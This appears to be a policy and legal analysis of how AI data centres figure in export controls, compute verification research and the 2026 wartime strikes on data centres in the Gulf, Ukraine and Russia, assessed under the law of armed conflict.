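The November rule abolished both authorisations but kept the general validated end-user programme, which had been used for chip factories in China. The data-centre programme exempted a site from repeated licensing if it let officials inspect it. Under section 744.24, the evidence comes mainly from operators' own checks of their customers. Katten advises operators to write audit and termination rights into their contracts, so much of the enforcement will depend on private companies.

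### Early reactions and legal doubts

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported three responses to the rule. China's foreign ministry said that Washington was overstretching the idea of national security and breaking understandings between the two governments, and it promised "necessary measures." John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had used for years. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy over Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier.

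Lawyers focused on whether the Bureau had the power to do this. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. If the Bureau needed the bill, parts of the rule may not survive a challenge in court. The Bureau can reply that section 744.24 still controls the movement of chips, an ordinary subject of export law, and merely attaches the requirement to what the data centre does with them. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for a data centre that already has all its chips and only signs a new tenant, because signing a tenant doesn't physically move any chips.

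The claim about the older control drew the sharpest criticism. The Bureau says companies that violated section 744.23, as it now interprets the rule, should report themselves. The National Law Review calls this interpretation retroactive because many companies had understood that they could lawfully rent computing to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about past deployments contestable.

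The Bureau's press release says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen a Bureau rule written by anyone else. WilmerHale takes the press release's wording as a sign that the government was divided about issuing the rule. If so, the officials who decide each licence application may be less committed to the rule than those who drafted it, and the case-by-case standard gives them a good deal of discretion.

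### China's controls on its own exports

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

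The Chinese draft exempts remote access, which the American rule restricts. The two governments are protecting different things. Washington wants to deny others the use of computing power, which a tenant gets wherever the chips are. A Chinese company that offers a model through an interface keeps the model on its own machines and can cut a customer off, but it loses that control once a copy is running in a foreign data centre. The exemption depends on how the company delivers the service, so it would apparently cover a foreign army as well as a foreign bank.

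China's controls on goods single out military users. In December 2024 the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. In the same notice it also banned, in principle, all exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in electronics and weapons. In November 2025 the ministry suspended the ban on the metals but kept the one on military users. This replaced a full ban on the metals with a partial exemption for civilian buyers. In January 2026 it announced a military ban for Japan that also covered any other use that would help strengthen Japan's armed forces.

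The wording of the Japanese ban leaves it unclear whether a civilian manufacturer that sells components to both car makers and shipyards is covered. The American ban is narrower but easier to get round. Gallium is fungible too, so when a civilian electronics firm buys some, existing stock can go to a defence contractor without either company breaking the ban.

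## Whether military and civilian computing can be separated and checked

The Red Cross wants an attacker to take into account the civilian machines in a data centre, and American licences for the H200 depend on a promise that no army will use the chips. Both require someone to be able to tell military computing from civilian computing. That ability depends on how fully the owner has separated them, and on whether the person checking is outside the site, inside the data hall or looking at the provider's own records.

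### From a separate site to a shared machine

The most complete separation is a site that does only military work. South Korea built one, the Defense Integrated Data Center, to hold sensitive defence documents and operational plans. North Korean hackers attacked it, and Just Security reports that civilian data and services were unaffected because the center hosted none. An attacker who knows that a defence ministry runs a site needs little more evidence that it is military, and an export official can deny exports to the whole site without harming a civilian customer.

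Finding such a site may be harder than classifying it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways to check compliance with a future AI treaty in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre does AI work, and may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, except perhaps by its cooling equipment.

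The next step down is a module, a self-contained data centre that an army can put where it needs one. Amazon makes them for the Pentagon to use in places with little infrastructure. A module in the open on a commercial campus would probably be visible from the air, but the image would not show who used it. Since it is a separate structure, even lawyers who treat a whole building as one target would have to assess it separately from the civilian halls nearby. Klonowska and Schmitt, writing in Just Security, do not know whether the Amazon sites in the Gulf had any military modules.

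In a dedicated hall, the army's machines have their own locked room but usually share power and cooling with the rest of the building. The room can't be identified from above, so an attacker would need a floor plan or an informant to locate it. An export inspector with access to the building could check the separation more easily, because the lease names the tenant and the inspector can count the chips in the room.

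The army's dedicated servers stand in the same rows as other customers' machines. The racks would look identical to someone walking through the hall, and only the provider's inventory would show which serial numbers are assigned to which customer.

When only software separates military from civilian computing, even an inspector inside the data hall cannot see the separation. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Microsoft's Azure cloud this way. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* describes a segregated environment for "sensitive workloads", with security that Microsoft staff and Israeli contractors designed together. The separation consisted of account permissions, encryption and network rules. The disks and processors were ordinary commercial machines in the Netherlands.

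Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a London defence institute, write in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that the big cloud companies do not publish their customers' names or where they run each customer's work, and that the work can move between regions almost without interruption. They think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel was using the buildings it hit in March.

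Armies therefore have a reason to prefer weak separation. A military-only site is easy to classify and exposed to attack, while a few accounts on pooled servers are almost impossible to find from outside. An attacker that obeys the presumption of civilian status would have to leave those accounts alone. One that ignores it may hit the wrong building, with civilians suffering most of the harm. ICT4Peace adds that putting military data and models in shared commercial clouds makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target, presumably including buildings with no military customer.

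### The defender's duty to keep them apart

The law partly limits the army's freedom to make this choice. The Red Cross's study of customary law includes the defender's duty to take precautions, known as passive precautions, and the American manual includes a version of it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the duty to computing, calling for states to separate, compartmentalise or otherwise shield civilian data and systems.

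Klonowska and Schmitt describe what this would require of an army that uses data centres. The army can avoid any centre that hosts civilian data or services, including those of civilian government departments. If it needs commercial capacity, it can keep its data, especially classified data, in centres physically separate from civilian ones. If it cannot do that, it can at least avoid centres that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

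The last measure reduces what civilians lose if an attack comes, but it does not make the building less of a target. It also requires knowing which essential services depend on which cloud sites, and Jarnecki and Sylvia say that most states lack a detailed picture of this. A defence ministry cannot avoid the hospitals' data centre if the health ministry does not know which one it is.

These obligations require only "feasible" steps, meaning those practicable in the circumstances, which include the success of a party's military operations. An army could argue that moving its targeting software off a commercial cloud in the middle of an offensive would make the offensive fail, and that would often be true. Two years earlier, the same army could have moved the software with only expense and some inconvenience. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) emphasise such earlier choices in *Data Centers at War*,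 arguing that peacetime decisions about where data centres stand and how states protect them may determine the risks civilians face once fighting starts.

The duty is also hard to apply to foreign customers. It covers civilian objects under a party's control, and an army that rents servers in another country controls little beyond its own accounts. The host government could forbid the rental or require a separate hall, but only if it knew about the tenant. Klonowska and Schmitt treat the duty as binding on American forces if they used the Gulf sites, but could not say whether anyone had breached it because there is no public information on whether any army used the sites.

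Under Article 51(8) of Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. An attacker therefore keeps these duties even if the defender has failed to separate military from civilian computing. In practice, no one is clearly responsible for enforcing the duty to separate before a strike, and afterwards the attacker's conduct gets most of the attention.

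### Why armies mix the work anyway

The commercial cloud has advantages in scale, access to the best chips, and cost. A private cluster costs about as much on a quiet day as during an offensive, whereas a cloud tenant can stop paying for capacity it is not using.

Wartime survival is another reason for militaries to share computing with civilians instead of separating it. A defence ministry that relies on one data centre of its own could lose its computing in a single strike. Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on a public cloud, and kept expanding its digital public services while Russia bombed the country. After the March strikes, Amazon advised its customers in the Gulf to move their work to regions outside the conflict. An army that has done this can keep working if a data centre is destroyed, because the provider has spare machines elsewhere, which other customers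 normally use.

An army could in principle get both by paying for several separate military sites in different places. The United States partly does so with the Pentagon's reserved cloud regions. For a smaller country, several underused data centres full of advanced chips would be very expensive, and a lawyer could reasonably call them impracticable.

### Customer checks, location checks and inspections

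Researchers have proposed many ways to check what a data centre does, mostly for treaties that would limit the training of powerful AI models. These methods depend on an operator who lets inspectors in, or at least tolerates their instruments, so a country at war could use very few of them on its enemy's data centres. They are more useful for export control, where the exporting government can demand access in return for the chips.

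The simplest check is of the customer's identity, which the November 2026 rule already requires suppliers to ask about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that cloud companies also commonly collect limited information about customers' workloads, and suggests that some governments could build on this. Identity checks can exclude a defence ministry that rents under its own name. They are much less effective against a front company, and they don't stop a civilian firm that also does work for an army.

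Location checks would use servers in known places to send a chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, and using several servers can narrow down the region. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that another machine can't answer for it. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs two to four years of work, mainly because a state with physical possession of a chip might extract the key. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it.

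Location checks can detect a server smuggled from Malaysia to China, but they do not identify who is using it. They would not detect a Chinese tenant using a server in Malaysia.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspections could begin in under a year, with inspectors matching chips to a register by serial number and leaving cameras to show if anyone moves them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The review cites a separate framework for AI audits, which rates the most demanding form of inspection as not yet feasible. That form includes visits at short notice, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors should also look for hidden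 rooms and compare their findings with records from companies that supply specialised data-centre parts.

Operators and governments would resist much of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that the Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory delayed Cold War arms control, and that the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and seismographs instead. It proposes that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. That would protect trade secrets, but verification would then depend entirely on what the remote equipment can detect.

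### What the power supply gives away

Researchers have tested electrical measurements more than any other kind. A chip's power draw changes with the work it does, and a meter on the cable can record it without relying on the operator's software.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open models or went through 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because power dips during the optimizer update in each step, when memory speed limits how fast the chip can rewrite the model's weights.

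They then tried to disguise training as inference, as a dishonest operator might. They tested splitting the update into chunks, throttling the chip, and dilution, which hides the training steps among decoy inference. A fourth method combined dilution with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights and so shortens the telltale dip. The table gives the share of disguised training that the detector caught, with ranges showing the variation across the 17 models.

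| Disguise | Detector trained on honest recordings only | Detector also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% |
| Update split into chunks | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra rule that looks for the dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with normal training of the whole model, so cheating slowed training substantially even when it worked. These are good results for one chip on a test bench, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not try a second chip or a hall of thousands. A real inspectorate would also need guarded probes on the operator's premises and probably its own staff there.

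A less demanding approach uses the chip's own readings. In Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a classifier using such readings caught 98.2 per cent of disguised training on average across twenty families of tricks, as Gargiulo and Kulp report, but only 42.6 per cent in the hardest case. The operator's software passes these readings on, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones from an approved job.

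Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask a different question that matters more for a shared cluster, namely how much undeclared work could hide behind declared work. An operator declares a civilian job, and an inspector reads the total energy used. The hidden work can't exceed either of two limits, which they express as fractions of everything the machine could have done in the period:

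energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C)

capacity limit = γ × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared job needs. Each operation of that job may use anywhere from r_low to r_high joules, and the inspector can't tell how much. An operator who cheats runs the declared job at r_low and uses the energy difference for hidden operations, each at the lowest possible energy, r_hidden. ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy used by idle chips, fans and the like. C is the most operations the machine could do in the period in the declared number format. The capacity limit reflects the machine time left for hidden work. If the declared job fills half the machine, and the hidden job uses a number format that runs twice as fast (γ = 2), the free half can do as many hidden operations as the whole machine could do in the declared format.

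The true ceiling is the smaller of the two limits. On Nvidia A100 chips it was 1.16 in the worst case, so the power reading ruled out almost nothing. That figure assumes every unknown favours the cheat at once, which may not be possible on a real machine. Even so, a schedule built to match the energy of honest work hid at least 41 per cent of capacity. If the inspector could also re-run the declared job under the same conditions, and the other restrictions were at their tightest, the ceiling fell to 5.9 per cent.

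Even 5.9 per cent of a large cluster is a lot of computing. In a cluster of 50,000 H100s, it would be nearly 3,000 chips if the A100 result carried over. The November rule requires a licence for renting about 760 to Chinese companies. A newer test, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses recordings of an H200 doing short bursts of training during a period declared as ordinary service to users.

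None of these experiments tried to tell military work from civilian work, and the method gives little reason to expect that they could. The electrical signature depends on the kind of calculation, and a model that transcribes phone calls for an insurance company multiplies the same matrices when it transcribes intercepted ones. Even checking the November rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems would require a more precise classifier, because this one sorts work into three broad classes and does not distinguish between types of inference.

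### Limiting what a cluster can do

Inspectors can sometimes restrict what a cluster can do without seeing what it is running. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the network by grouping chips into pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to everything outside. Inspectors could confirm the cabling with visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

Limiting the data rate between pods, or groups of machines, works because training moves far more data between machines than answering questions does. In one calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, each pod in ordinary training must exchange about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod that answers users needs to receive only about 85 kilobytes of text a second. Newer training methods communicate less often and compress what they send. Assuming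 that these together save a factor of 10,000, training would still need 13.1 megabytes a second. The proposed cap of 125 kilobytes a second leaves room for users' text and, even with those savings, makes training across pods about a hundred times slower. Loading the model through such a connection would take 75 days, so operators would need a supervised switch to a faster mode every couple of days.

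These numbers are illustrative, and more efficient training methods could make them obsolete. The cap has some appeal as a partial exemption from export controls, since a government could allow a foreign cluster to run models but not to train large ones. It would do little to prevent military use, however, because sorting images, translating intercepts and ranking targets are all inference, which the cap deliberately allows.

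The proposal that comes closest to detecting military use is an inference classifier, a small program on the chips that would examine each request and response and report only whether they were permitted. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it could be ready in one to two years and cost less than a tenth as much as running the model. It could miss many individual violations and still be useful, because a serious violator would send thousands of requests. Inspectors would have to make sure that no request bypassed it, and someone would have to review flagged requests without leaking secrets. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a broad ban on a subject is easier to enforce than a ban on a purpose. A ban on military use is a ban on a purpose, and a request to plan lorry routes or summarise a phone call can be either civilian or military.

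An army would never let a foreign inspector's classifier read its requests. But the classifier could be used in a facility whose operator promises to serve no military customers. It would read only civilian requests if the promise were true, and it could make a false promise riskier. Banks and hospitals might object to it almost as strongly as an army would.

### Sites that AI shares with other work or with the military

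Scher and Thiergart recommend avoiding shared sites. In their appendix, they advise keeping AI data centres separate from other computing, because many security, verification and enforcement measures would otherwise also apply to machines unrelated to AI. Measuring a whole building's power use is also useless if other power-hungry work runs there. They also recommend keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites, where inspectors and even chip tracking could expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. They rate both steps as highly feasible within one to two years.

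The 2025 draft treaty is more flexible. It would require continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared clusters, but inspectors could vary their methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. If they still could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would fully close a shared cluster, so civilian tenants would lose service because of doubts about other users' work.

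Separation and checking therefore depend on each other. Inspectors want military work out of the building before they start, but they can't confirm that it is gone until they inspect. A new site can avoid this problem if the operator accepts conditions before the first chips arrive, but it is too late for most existing clouds to do so. The later power tests don't solve the problem, because a probe on each chip's cable avoids the noise from neighbouring machines but still requires access to every rack.

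### Models that change hands without a trace

Even if civilian and military data centres were separate and inspected, an army could use a model trained in a civilian one. A trained model is a file of numbers. At 16 bits per number, Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk and would cross a 100-gigabit link in a little over a minute. Training it took thousands of chips working together, but running it takes far fewer. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart put the minimum for some of the best models at around ten chips, so an army could copy a model that a company had trained for shop assistants and run it on a rack in a barracks the same evening.

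When an army runs its own copy of a model trained in a civilian data centre, the data centre's power draw, customer list and chips stay the same, and the people who work there may not know. If the company that trained the model has published the weights for anyone to download, it will not know either. Bombing the data centre would destroy one copy of the model and leave the army's untouched. The export conditions on H200s forbid military users to run algorithms trained on those chips, but an inspector at the data centre would find no sign of a breach.

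One remedy is to hold the weights inside a guarded data centre and require every user to run the model there. Scher and Thiergart suggest strictly limiting how much data may leave, or keeping a small part of the model, such as a single layer, at a monitored site so that the rest is useless without it. The second idea needs one to five years of development, and neither can protect models that are already public.

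Using a model on a provider's servers leaves a trace only in the provider's records. Microsoft sells language translation to Israel's defence ministry and to businesses worldwide. The same servers can handle military and civilian requests within the same second, and the requests differ only in the account and the text.

Computing is fungible within a provider, between providers and across borders. A provider can give a military customer the machines that a civilian customer has just released, an army can move its work to another region or another company, and a firm that rents capacity abroad can free its own chips at home for a defence contract. Nuclear exporters have argued for decades about similar substitution of fuel. The main difference is that computing can be substituted faster because, unlike cloud access, reactor fuel has to be shipped.

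### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025 Microsoft stopped one military use of its Azure cloud while leaving the site and its other customers alone. On 6 August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure on a vast scale. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defence ministry. Some later accounts, including the Just Security analysis, put the cut-off in October.

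The scope was limited to specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services, according to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). Smith does not name the unit, which press reports identify as Unit 8200. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Microsoft confirms in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it still sells the ministry software, professional services, cloud computing and AI. The National covered the summary in *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (June 2026).

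Microsoft acted because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, not because the use was military. An army that used the same storage for artillery tables would apparently have broken no rule. This distinction between uses by one military customer is finer than any that export licences or strikes have made, and Microsoft could enforce it because it controlled the accounts. An article in Lawfare calls this power a "kill switch" and notes that private companies now hold it as well as governments.

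Microsoft found the problem late and with outside help. TRT World reports that the system had been running since 2022. Microsoft says that neither it nor its law firm, Covington & Burling, ever opened the ministry's files. They worked from the company's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and found evidence of storage use in the Netherlands and of AI services that supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft's promises of privacy kept it from seeing. This supports Scher and Thiergart's view that whistleblowers are among the more dependable checks. It also shows that a provider that protects customers' privacy by never looking at their content can enforce a rule about use only when somebody else tells it what the content is.

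Microsoft has since changed how it reviews national-security contracts before signing them and given employees an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. These changes may bring such cases to light sooner, but they don't affect what a customer can do after a provider cuts it off. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's account that the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Dutch data centre and moved it hastily once the story appeared. Sources told the Guardian that the recordings might be going to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment.

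## What attacks on data centres have achieved and cost

Microsoft controlled the accounts on its service, so it could cut off one Israeli unit and keep serving everyone else. The armed forces that attacked data centres in 2026 had no such control and used drones and missiles, mostly against commercial sites whose military use nobody has publicly shown. These attacks are the first real evidence on whether the gain from hitting a whole shared site justifies the harm to civilians.

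### The Gulf and Tehran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. Before sunrise on 1 March, according to RUSI, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Most accounts give the same date, but The Intercept (2026) says the strikes came three days after the bombing began. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site.

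People in the Emirates could not open banking and food-delivery apps, and the data centres there were still not working normally eleven days later. SMEX reports that Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's Bahrain facilities again in March and April, and that Amazon expected full restoration to take months.

Iran said it wanted to find out how the centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. RUSI's analysts suggest other motives: scaring off investors after Gulf governments had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, warning anyone who helped the American military, and disrupting daily life. According to a simpler explanation in an analysis republished by Georgia Tech, Iran hit the buildings because they were easy targets. They are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own. Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles at the Emirates and Bahrain,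 and those that got through also hit airports and hotels.

The threats grew after the first strikes. Tasnim published its list of "enemy technology infrastructure" about ten days later, and on 31 March Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir and other American companies as targets. The Financial Times reported a further drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April. State media claimed a hit on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day, but no other public evidence supports the claim.

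The American military depends on Amazon. RUSI notes that Amazon hosts Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, and American forces reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude, which also runs on Amazon's cloud, during the war. But Pentagon data normally has to stay in the United States or on Pentagon premises. According to Just Security, if any armed force used the Gulf sites, it was probably to run AI close to the fighting. There is no public evidence that any force used them, or that the strikes slowed any American or Israeli operation.

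Attacks also hit data centres in Iran. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a Tehran data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah, according to a Jerusalem Post report cited in Georgia Tech's article. SMEX counts at least two data centres hit in the city, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. A site that the Guard uses for operations would be much easier to justify attacking than a bank's. Neither account includes an official reason for the strikes, the extent of the damage or any effect on Iranian forces.

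### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian providers

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites in September. On 23 September it destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company, according to a Scientific American article cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*. The wider attack killed two people and injured more than 40, according to УНН's *россия нанесла удары по крупным украинским дата-центрам* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* cites a BBC report that a drone strike on a data centre in Kyiv's business district killed four people nearby.

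The September attacks left about 100,000 households without internet. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said they also threatened the rapid alerts that warn people of incoming missiles and drones. If someone foreseeably dies because an alert fails, the attacker should have counted that death under every reading of the proportionality rule.

Russia's Defence Ministry alleged a military use for nearly every site Russia hit. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), an article on the Dnipro strike of 2 December, lists most of them.

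| When | Site | Military use that Russia alleged |
|---|---|---|
| September | De Novo, Kyiv | Processing intelligence |
| September | New-Telco | Exchanging the defence ministry's internet traffic |
| September | United DC | International communications for the intelligence services |
| September | Datagroup | Work for military intelligence |
| Late September | Vodafone, Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Kyiv | Internet and mobile service for the army |
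| Late September | Be-Mobile and Parkovy, Kyiv | Processing and transmitting data for the army |
| Early October | "ATM Ukrsibbank" data centre, Kyiv | Collecting, processing and storing intelligence |
| Late November | MKM Telecom | Communications and logistics for the army |
| 2 December | A data centre in Dnipro | Internet for processing intelligence and satellite images |

If these allegations are true, processing intelligence would be a strong ground for an attack. Selling the army internet access would be a weaker one, because almost any large telecoms company in a country at war does that, and the ministry could say the same of nearly all of them. CNews gives no evidence for any of the claims, and neither do the ministry statements it quotes. Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* describes the late November strike, which hit server rooms,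 but the ministry did not say where they were.

Other Russian statements suggest that Russia welcomed the loss of civilian service. InternetUA's *Цифровий детокс* (2026) reports that on 27 September the ministry described the strikes as a compulsory "digital detox" in a post illustrated with an AI-generated picture of a diving drone. Rustem Klupov, a retired Russian colonel, said in the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026) that the aim was to disrupt the infrastructure behind Ukraine's state, army and economy. He predicted that the results would soon show in Russian advances around Kharkiv and Sumy and in Ukraine's approach to negotiations, though few lawyers would accept pressure on negotiators as a military advantage.

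Another Russian analyst, Alexei Leonkov, said that the Kyiv centres had a "dual role", officially providing internet access and unofficially serving as part of the army's command system. But he conceded, in Sputnik's *Russia’s Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine’s Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026), that Ukraine would keep some digital capabilities because it could use data centres in places such as Estonia. He expected the strikes to begin affecting Ukraine's military command, though there is no public sign so far that they have impaired it. He added that importing and reconnecting new equipment would be extremely expensive.

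### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine struck back in October, mainly at Yandex, the company often called Russia's Google. On 8 October drones set fire to its data centre at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The site shut down completely but nobody was hurt, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. The Kyiv Independent's *Drones strike another Yandex data center in Russia* reports that the site housed tens of thousands of servers and two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI models. Russian Railways and the mobile operator MegaFon had service problems.

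The next night drones disabled several modules of a much larger Yandex site in the Kaluga region. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives the site's size as 63 megawatts and 1.4 million square feet. Yandex reported no injuries there, but drones injured nine people elsewhere in the region.

On 11 October a strike shut down Yandex's Vladimir data centre, a 40 to 50 megawatt facility with room for 2,880 racks. The Free Press Journal, citing the Kyiv Post, reports that more than 80 services failed, including a voice assistant, cloud storage and the interface to Yandex's AI models. The strikes also harmed civilians in ways unrelated to computing. The regional governor said they damaged electrical substations and cut power in parts of the city, and that crews had to restore heating and water.

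After the three strikes, Yandex's traffic fell by 94 per cent, according to the CNA commentary *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres*. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a digital security research group at Aalto University and Oxford, reports that the outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. The glucose monitor failures come closest to the physical harm that an attacker must count, since a diabetic without readings can fall seriously ill, though there are no public reports that anyone did.

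Drones hit a Sberbank data centre at Balakovo, in the Saratov region, on 14 October. América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios* calls it the bank's data centre and AI hub, while Mint says it was still under construction. A senior bank official said the attack had not affected operations, which would make sense if the site was not yet fully in use. Four days later drones struck a St Petersburg data centre that serves the social network VKontakte.

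Six of the twelve large data centres belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VK, which owns VKontakte, came under attack in October, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian article *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026). TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* reports that the attacks also affected a facility linked to the Federal Tax Service.

The military effect is as uncertain as in the Gulf. LB.ua says that Russian data centres coordinate military supplies and process intelligence, so losing servers causes chaos behind the front, but gives no example from any of the six sites. DIESL found that only about 5 per cent of Russian public-sector internet domains appear to depend directly on Yandex. This suggests that the strikes harmed businesses more than the state, although domain records do not show where an army runs its software.

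President Zelensky said Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centres had made it "easier to breathe" on social media by silencing Russian bots. Analysts at CAT-UA, a Ukrainian group, recorded less activity from bot networks. But independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, which summarises a Politico report. In the same report, Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, says that hosting bots or propaganda accounts does not by itself make a data centre a lawful target.

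### Retaliation as a justification

Zelensky publicly explained the strikes mainly as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he said after the Sasovo strike, pointing out that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres. In *Data Center Strikes*, Fakti.bg's translation of a Politico article, an unnamed senior official says Ukraine wanted to show that "both sides can play in this game". The article also says the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications.

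In *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, published by Just Security at the end of October, Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, and Michael Schmitt (2026) examine both governments' reasoning and address four legal questions that the attacks raise. According to Коледа (2026), in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, they conclude that Ukraine has not shown that the Russian sites had a military use, so its strikes may have broken the law of armed conflict. Her summary appeared on ANNA News, a pro-Russian site, and covers only their criticism of Ukraine. That does not mean they approved of Russia's strikes, since the test for a military objective is the same for both sides.

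The argument from retaliation fails for a separate reason. Article 52(1) of Protocol I, to which Russia and Ukraine are both parties, prohibits making civilian objects "the object of attack or of reprisals". Whatever Russia had done first, Ukraine could lawfully attack a Yandex data centre only if the centre was doing military work and the attack complied with the other rules.

Milanovic and Schmitt had already considered retaliation in the Lieber Institute's *The Kerch Strait Bridge Attack, Retaliation, and International Law*, after Russia bombarded Ukrainian cities following the 2022 explosion on the bridge. They concluded that the attack on the bridge was lawful but that much of the Russian response was not. According to the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023), President Putin defended his 2022 strikes on Ukraine's power supply by asking "who started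 it?" Zelensky's explanation for the October strikes has the same weakness, although his government was answering attacks on the same kind of target.

Russia alleged a military use for each site, which would be a relevant justification if it were true and Russia had good evidence before it attacked. Ukraine publicly described its attacks as retaliation, which cannot justify attacking a civilian site, and said much less about what each building did. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI told Politico that such attacks probably violate the law of armed conflict.

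Retaliation did not persuade Russia to stop. Russia hit MKM Telecom in late November and Dnipro on 2 December, though it might have attacked more often without the October strikes.

### Why there is so little proof

No attacker in these cases has published evidence that lets outsiders confirm military use. Cloud companies do not disclose where each customer's software runs, and an army that rents servers has good reason to keep that secret. The attacker may know about the tenant only from an informant or an intercepted message, and publishing that would expose the source. The law requires the attacker to have adequate information before the attack, but does not require the attacker to make that information public.

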